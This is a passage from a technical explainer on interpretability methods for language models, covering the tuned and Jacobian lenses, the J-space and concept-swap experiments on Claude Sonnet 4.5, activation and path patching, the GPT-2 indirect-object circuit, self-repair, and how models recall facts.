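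Training the lens takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens predicts the model's final output better than the logit lens does in every model family tested, with far less bias. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with little loss of accuracy.

A lens can predict the final output well but be a poor guide to what the stream contains at the layer being read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model could reach only through the unstated concept "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward. In some layers, "Mars" appeared lower in the list, displaced by the answer.

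In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. The tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens there came from bₗ, which is the same for every text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a lens that is not trained to predict anything. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the final stream responds to a small change at layer l. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the output per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the input. For each layer they compute

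Jₗ = average of ∂xₙ(t′) / ∂xₗ(t)

over many prompts, over all source positions t in each prompt, and over all target positions t′ from t onward. The lens then applies the usual last steps:

J-lens(xₗ) = U · norm(Jₗxₗ)

On any one prompt, the slopes depend on how the model is using a concept there. Averaging over prompts and source positions keeps the effects that a direction has in most contexts. Averaging over later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may output later but not next. For example, in a text about Michael Jordan, the stream at "Jordan" may already contain "basketball", although that is an unlikely next word.

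The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix. At a single position the final stream is xₗ plus the later writes, so its Jacobian is

∂xₙ(t) / ∂xₗ(t) = I + ∂(later writes) / ∂xₗ(t)

If we ignore the other positions and assume that later writes do not depend on xₗ, only the identity matrix I remains. Few writes are left near the end of the network, so the two lenses agree there. In earlier layers, the second term includes the changes of coordinates that the logit lens misses.

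Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, though ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

### Why a regression skips ahead

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but only one of them reads the answer before it is in the stream. A toy model can help explain why. Suppose the stream at some layer contains "spider" with strength s, which is 1 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest. The later layers pass s on unchanged, and one neuron adds "eight" with strength 6 × max(0, s − ½). When s is 1, the final stream therefore contains "spider" with strength 1 and "eight" with strength 3. Both lenses read the earlier layer, where "eight" is not yet present.

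| Method | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian on the spider prompt alone | 1 | 6 |
| Jacobian averaged over all 100 prompts | 1 | 0.06 |

A regression fits a line through the data, where "eight" goes from 0 to 3 as s goes from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore 3, and "eight" outranks "spider", the concept that leads to it. The Jacobian on the spider prompt alone does even worse, because the neuron is active there and gives "eight" a slope of 6. On the other 99 prompts the neuron is off, and a tiny change in s would not switch it on. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the slope for "eight" is therefore only 0.06, while "spider" has a slope of 1 on every prompt.

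The logit lens also gives the right answer here, but only because the toy model uses the same coordinates at every layer. The tuned lens minimises a divergence between probabilities instead of a squared error, but it learns from the same correlations. The average Jacobian tends not to skip ahead to what later layers compute, but it would if the neuron were active on most prompts.

Neel Nanda explains the difference in much the same way in his invited review, which Anthropic published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A regression gives the best guess of what the final layer will contain when "basketball" is present at the current layer, including everything that later layers usually derive from it. A Jacobian gives the effect of adding a little more "basketball", too little to set off that further processing.

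To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the logit lens modestly on two sets, one of them two-step factual questions, and substantially on the other four, which included rhymes and the order of arithmetic operations.

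The order is nearly reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So the tuned lens is still the better choice for tracking when a prediction settles, while the J-lens is better for finding the concepts behind it.

### Reading a prompt

A J-lens reading is a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer, and each cell holds a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Sonnet 4.5 only counts to five in its answer. In the middle layers, "halfway" and "done" appear among the top words as the count proceeds, although neither is in the prompt or the answer. Words related to the instruction to introspect, such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness", also rank near the top. In the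 last few layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

The grid shows that the stream contains information about the task and the model's progress on it, but not that the model introspected. An instruction to introspect could make words like "thoughts" appear even if the model didn't examine its internal states.

We also need a reason to expect that words the model might output later describe what it is computing now. Nanda starts from the fact that a model which solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results in the stream. If many components produce and use a concept such as "basketball", a single direction for it means they don't each need their own format, like a standard interface in software. One common use of a concept is to output its name, so the shared direction should have some effect on that word's logit.

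Nanda also guesses at how training could settle on such directions. Any direction would work if all components used the same one. Different prompts would push the choice in different ways, and these pushes would mostly cancel out, but a slight pull towards the output direction would recur and add up. Nobody has tested this. By the same reasoning, a concept that only one component writes and only one other reads needn't lie along a shared direction, so the J-lens could miss it.

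### The J-space and its size

Each row of UJₗ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer l for one vocabulary token. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector and the stream. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so almost any stream vector can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors, and finding such a combination gives little information about the stream vector.

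Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less. The J-space component of a stream vector is the point in this set nearest to that vector, which they approximate with a search algorithm. The remainder of the vector is its non-J-space component.

The J-space is not a region with its own coordinates, despite its name. If three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the J-space with k = 1 consists of three rays from the origin. With k = 2, it consists of the three wedges between pairs of rays, which together fill the plane. The definition is useful only if k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

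*J-Space* measured how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a vector from a random set would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what the random set explained. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the dimensions or holds a tenth of the information. Most of the variation in the stream lies elsewhere, and much of it seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping.

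The 25 active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the top 25 at one or more layers, and only one or two were there at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, almost the whole list of 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The lens was evidently picking up the category, which appeared as the names of its members.

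### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens vectors can also be used to change the stream. To replace concept s with concept t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [vₛ vₜ] and compute

c = V⁺x

x′ = x + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of vₛ and vₜ that best reproduce x. The function σ swaps these two amounts. The part of x perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

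Suppose vₛ = (1, 0, 0), vₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The dot products of x with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, which are larger than the amounts of vₛ and vₜ in x because the vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, c = (3, 1), since 3vₛ + vₜ = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Exchanging them gives amounts of 1 and 3, so x′ = (2.8, 2.4, 5), with the third coordinate unchanged.

In the main test, which covered 14 categories, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a given category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one run, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, it answered "Rugby". Across all categories, they picked replacements at random from items outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap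 moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials.

This success is unsurprising, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make the model more likely to output a word. The researchers therefore also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder.

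| Vectors swapped | Replacement among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The J-space component held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. The researchers scaled all changes to the same size, so the strength of the intervention does not explain the gap between 59% and 5%. When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, the rest of the vector had no effect. Its small earlier effect must have come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

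A second experiment separated the ability to report a concept from a general tendency to output its name. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, then added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The model named the injected concept in most trials, but only when its reply reached the point of reporting it. The J-space component of a concept vector again worked almost as well, and the remainder rarely worked.

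Both experiments are good evidence that the J-space component determines which word the model reports, but weaker evidence that it has a special role in the rest of the computation, because the split selects for directions that promote words. Swaps that change an unstated step of a multi-step inference, and ablations of the J-space during such tasks, test that role more directly.

### Where the readings fall short

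The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried the template lens, which averages the stream at the end of passages that lead up to a chosen word. It then subtracts the average for other words and corrects for how the stream's coordinates vary together, giving a vector for words of any length. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much less accurate for longer ones. But the template lens learns from correlations, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

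Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the concepts relate. If "dog", "man" and "bite" all rank high, the list doesn't show who bit whom.

The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Either the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is too crude an approximation over so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not determine which explanation is correct, so a concept may be present in an early layer even if the reading doesn't show the word for it.

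Some readings in later layers make no sense either, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. Readings that only seem meaningful are harder to notice. A prompt of 100 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words for each token at each layer, gives 25,000 words, and anyone looking for signs of deception will probably find a few that fit. Nanda expects many false positives, some from the method and some from how people interpret the results. He thinks the lens is good for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them, including in audits of deployed models.

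Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a J-lens based on 25 prompts. The verbal-report swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked well. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This would be expected if, for example, the directions for "France" and "Paris" were closely related and the swap changed the answer directly. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

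Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up. The replication supports the lens as a way to read concepts in another company's model, but the evidence for the claims about unstated reasoning steps still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. In the Qwen work, phrases meaning "what does it mean" unexpectedly ranked high after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might or might not be from a poem. Subtracting these phrases' vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. This preliminary result suggests that the single-token limit may hide such concepts when the vocabulary is English, because English has no single token for them.

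### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The comparison is about how the J-space functions, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

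In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the label. He argues that the J-lens picks out whatever is likely to affect the model's words, so finding that the model can report those contents is close to circular. He cites the paper's own statement that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, captures "much of the workspace-like structure". He adds that an outside analysis of open models did not find the sharp division into groups of layers that the paper shows for Sonnet 4.5.

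Hoel is right that the logit lens recovers a good deal. It needs no fitting, and in late layers there is little reason to use anything else. The readings still aren't trivial, because both lenses can find a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Hoel objects to the theory of consciousness built on the readings, but he accepts that reportable information may help models reason in several steps.

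None of the invited reviewers rejects the label, but they differ over how much the experiments establish. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, though they note that a transformer largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that maintains the brain's workspace. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness find strong evidence for a set of representations that the model can report and reason with, but want more evidence before they accept that these form a single system. Their caution seems justified, because the J-lens selects all its vectors by the same criterion, which could explain the properties the vectors share.

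## How do researchers show that a reading affects the output?

The residual stream can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. If every later layer reads along directions perpendicular to the one that encodes a concept, changing the vector's value along that concept's direction has no effect. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from a test on GPT-2 XL, where some neurons tracked a concept closely but had little or no effect on predictions that depended on it. To show that a reading matters, researchers have to change the vector, let the model finish its run and measure the output.

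### Direct and indirect effects

A write can affect the output directly, by entering the final sum, and indirectly, through later components that read it and adjust their own writes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with definitions from causal inference. The total effect of replacing a write is the change in the output when everything after it recomputes. The direct effect is the change when the write is replaced but all other writes keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change when the write keeps its original value but later writes take the values they would have had after the replacement.

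Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and a later MLP adds another 1 because it reads what the head wrote to the residual stream. Removing the head then has a direct effect of −2, an indirect effect of −1 and a total effect of −3. In a real model, the direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect, because later components are non-linear.

Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect with the normalisation divisor frozen. Only components at the last position can have a direct effect, because an attention head must carry forward anything computed at an earlier position. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

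### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To test one attention head, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and store the head's output.
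2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run) and record the logits.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but insert the stored vector in place of the head's own output and let all later layers recompute.

If L is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the result is

fraction restored = (L patched − L corrupted) / (L clean − L corrupted)

If L is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after the patch, the head has restored 2/8, or 25%, of the difference.

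Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much of the difference disappears. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads each supply enough information for the model to answer "Paris". Inserting either head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, but inserting either head's corrupted output into the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still supplies the information.

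A successful patch shows that the vector contained information that differs between the two prompts, and that later layers can use it to produce the answer. It does not show that the model computed the information there. For example, replacing the entire stream at the last position after the last layer always restores 100%, because the computation is over by then. Patching also doesn't reveal information that the prompts share. The answer to both prompts here is a city, so a component that promotes all city names writes nearly the same vector in both runs, and patching it has almost no effect.

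The percentage of the logit difference that a patch removes can also mislead. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 50.5%. A patch that lowers this to 50.25% removes about half the logit difference, yet the model's answer stays the same.

### Three ways to remove a write

Ablation tests what a model loses without a component, but the component's write has to be replaced with something.

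| Ablation | Replacement | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero is a neutral input for later layers |
| Mean | The component's average write over a set of prompts | The average contains nothing useful for the task |
| Resample | The component's write on another prompt | The other prompt supplies no relevant information |

Zero ablation is the crudest choice because later components may rely on a write's average value as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant, but removes only what varies across the chosen prompts. If all of them contain a repeated name, the average still contains the information that a name was repeated. Resample ablation inserts a vector that the model produces on another prompt, but the result depends on which prompt is used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts. Even a realistic vector can combine with the rest of the stream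 in a way that no actual text would produce.

### Path patching and a worked example

Activation patching measures a total effect, so it doesn't show which later components pass the effect on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the route from one head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and record every head's output on each.
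2. Run the original prompt with the sending head's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only through the stream and the MLPs. If the receiver is the final stream, the method measures nearly the same thing as the direct effect defined above, but also includes effects through MLPs.

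Wang and colleagues used the method to explain how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit (a subset of the model's components and connections) of 26 heads in seven groups. They worked backwards from the logits and took the altered writes from sentences with three unrelated names.

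Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head to the logits and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose replacement sharply reduced the logit difference. These **name mover heads** put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that the heads copy names, the researchers multiplied the stream at various names by the heads' weights and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing either of two other heads increased the logit difference. These **negative name mover heads** lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss in training when the model is wrong.

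The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's attention depends on the match between a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier position, while its value vectors determine what it copies. They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four **S-inhibition heads** in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John). When they replaced the signal from all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

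The S-inhibition heads could transmit which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To tell these possibilities apart, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order, or both. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
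| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

The researchers patched into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two groups of heads that act at the second "John". **Duplicate token heads** attend to the first "John", and **induction heads** attend to the word after it. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by promoting "B" after "A B … A", but here their output mainly indicates a position. Patching both groups with outputs for the wrong position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions caused less than 8% of that reduction. The researchers then patched into the induction heads' keys and found **previous token heads**, which record at each position which token came before it.

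The seventh group, the **backup name mover heads**, only became important when the researchers removed the name movers.

### How much the circuit explains

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This test is too easy to pass, though, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

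They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when they chose heads at random or removed whole groups. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit is missing parts that the model can use.

The 87% also depends on MLPs that the circuit does not explain, because the researchers left all MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

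Knowing the circuit did help to predict a failure. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should make it less reliable. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised the rate at which GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

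### Self-repair

Removing all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and named it the hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads.

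In one study, researchers used 1,209 factual prompts to test how later layers respond when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They replaced one layer's output at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. After they removed an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

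The change in the MLPs can look like repair even though no other component has taken over the removed component's function. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That figure correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but the head's direct contribution was 1.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Part of it came from normalisation, because removing a head usually reduces the divisor and so enlarges every other contribution. They roughly estimate that this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in a small model, zero ablation reduced the divisor on all the tokens where the head mattered most, and resample ablation reduced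 it on 91% of them. They therefore recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model's prediction improved after an ablation. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. But most repair is incomplete, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so ablation still tends to find the main ones. Ablation is less reliable for components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

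Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer. The average cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite vectors, was about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's write, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the write, the next layer wrote partly in the missing direction, especially early in the network. An ablation therefore removes some material that the next layer would have cancelled anyway. The pattern can't explain self-repair in general, because GPT-2 has backup heads but was one of the two families without it.

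### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

A whole head or MLP may contain many concepts, so researchers also patch single directions. With v as a vector of length one, they replace only the amount of v in the corrupted vector:

x′ = x + (v·x_clean − v·x)v

The concept swaps with J-lens vectors in the previous section closely resemble this method. Makelov and colleagues warn that such a patch can have the intended effect through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

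Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input s, its three hidden values are (s, 0, s), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the values for an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch left the third value, which normally carries the input, unchanged. It used the difference in the first value to make the second nonzero. Because the output matches an input of 5, the patch can look as if it found where the network stores its input.

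To look for this in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that transmit the position signal in the name task.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

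One direction in the MLP had a large effect, which is suspicious because replacing the whole MLP slightly helped the model. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its neuron space cannot affect the output. A search can exploit these disconnected directions. The direction in the residual stream did much better and was consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads.

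Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that removing a direction's disconnected part, as the test requires, would rule out even the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input. They calculate that patching what remains of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

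That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length one, which gives the full output of 5. The suspicious direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect that output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 has hundreds of such directions, so the test can distinguish them, and the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is informative.

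Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and their own search also found almost no position information in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a consistent shift in the logits matters even when one component can't change the answer alone. The two groups largely agree about where the model stores the position signal. Their dispute gives anyone using these patches a reason to compare a direction with the whole component and to test it on prompts not used in the search.

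### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Finding the circuit for the name task took a lot of manual work. Newer methods use gradients to estimate every component's patching effect at once, which makes it practical to compare circuits across many prompts and tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including the name task, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit was the set of units kept in at least half of its examples.

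Researchers measured how much of each example's circuit belonged to the shared task circuit. They also tested whether removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit did.

| Units | Typical share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
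| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to a task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Removing such a component damages many tasks, so a large drop in accuracy does not show that it has a special role in the task being studied. Neuron circuits were specific to a task, but mostly different neurons appeared in them from one example to the next. In a smaller test on one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

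These results undermine the practice of treating a high-scoring set of components as an explanation of one ability. They don't refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, because their analysis left out the MLPs and treated the same head at different positions as separate units. Wang and colleagues also tested what many of the heads do, which an automatic ranking doesn't do.

The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani used a second method, its component circuits and the first method's circuits for the same task had on average only 23% of their combined components in common. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common.

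## How do models recall facts and combine them?

In the name task, the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt, but to complete "Beats Music is owned by", it has to supply "Apple" from its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J do this. The paper calls "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation and "Apple" the attribute. For each model, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

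### Recalling a single fact

Because only attention moves information between positions, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject, or to the other words, in several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the attribute by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last position before the decisive information about the subject does.

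To see what the subject's position contains by then, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens after layer 40 include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across all subjects, they measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rises through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's input embeddings. Deleting the MLP writes of ten consecutive early layers cut it by about 88%, while deleting attention writes cut it by less than 30%.

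The early MLPs add a wide range of information about the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", they do this without access to the relation "is owned by", which comes later in the text. Attention heads at the last position then extract the relevant attribute, here the owner. On 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL wrote a vector whose top-ranked token was the attribute. At the subject's position, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not just copying the top-ranked token. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of at least one head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the attribute, which suggests that attention heads store some facts too.

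The Wikipedia measure counts related words rather than checking whether facts are correct, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The blocking experiments don't depend on either method, so the order in which information reaches the last position is the best-supported part of the account.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) revises the extraction step by describing "relation heads", which attend to the relation but hardly at all to the subject, and promote many possible answers of the right kind. Suppose the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in. Heads that attend to the subject might add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads might add 2 to both "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then has the highest total, 4, although neither group of heads raised it above all other answers. This also explains why wrong countries often rank high among a model's answers. Preliminary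 results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to tell five relations apart just before the model produced the attribute. Probes that received each head's write separately were right about 90% of the time, compared with 75–87% for probes on the combined attention vector. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes received only the part of each write that came from the subject's last token. This fits the finding that much of the information about the relation comes from other positions, though a probe can't show that the model uses that information.

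Early MLPs may not play the same role in every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject's embedding and then restored the output of one component at a time. Restoring early MLPs helped most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. If those attention layers were essential, replacing their outputs with noisy ones should have reduced the effect of restoring the stream, but it hardly did. A third test, which set the outputs to zero, again suggested that attention mattered more. The difference between families is probably real, but its size is unclear because the tests conflict.

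### When one matrix is enough

How complicated is the step from subject to attribute? For many relations, a single linear map approximates it, as Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. If s is the stream vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and F(s) is the final vector at the end of the prompt, then

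F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Over eight examples of the relation, W is the average Jacobian of F, and b is the average of F(s) minus the Jacobian times s. The factor β is greater than 1 because the Jacobian underestimates how far the output moves. For the relation "plays the instrument", the map should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that the unembedding decodes to "trumpet". The J-lens uses the same kind of approximation, but averages over general text instead of examples of one relation.

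Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, a linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. The model must extract those names in some less direct way.

Inverting the map gives a way to change the model's answer. If o is the final vector for Miles Davis and o′ the one for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the stream at "Miles Davis" should produce "guitar". In practice the researchers used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. The edits tended to work better for relations that the maps described more accurately (correlation 0.84), which is evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

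The maps can find a fact even when the model fails to state it. When a prompt contains two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by a question about the capital, GPT-J nearly always repeats the falsehood. On prompts like this, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while a map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked it first 54% of the time.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* why some relations are easier to decode with a linear map than others. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, a linear map matched the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a variant of the J-lens from prompts that name no relation, such as "France is known for". The higher this lens ranked the answers to a relation, the better the linear map for that relation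 worked, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A relation may therefore look linear because its answer is already prominent at the subject's position, rather than because the relation itself is simple.

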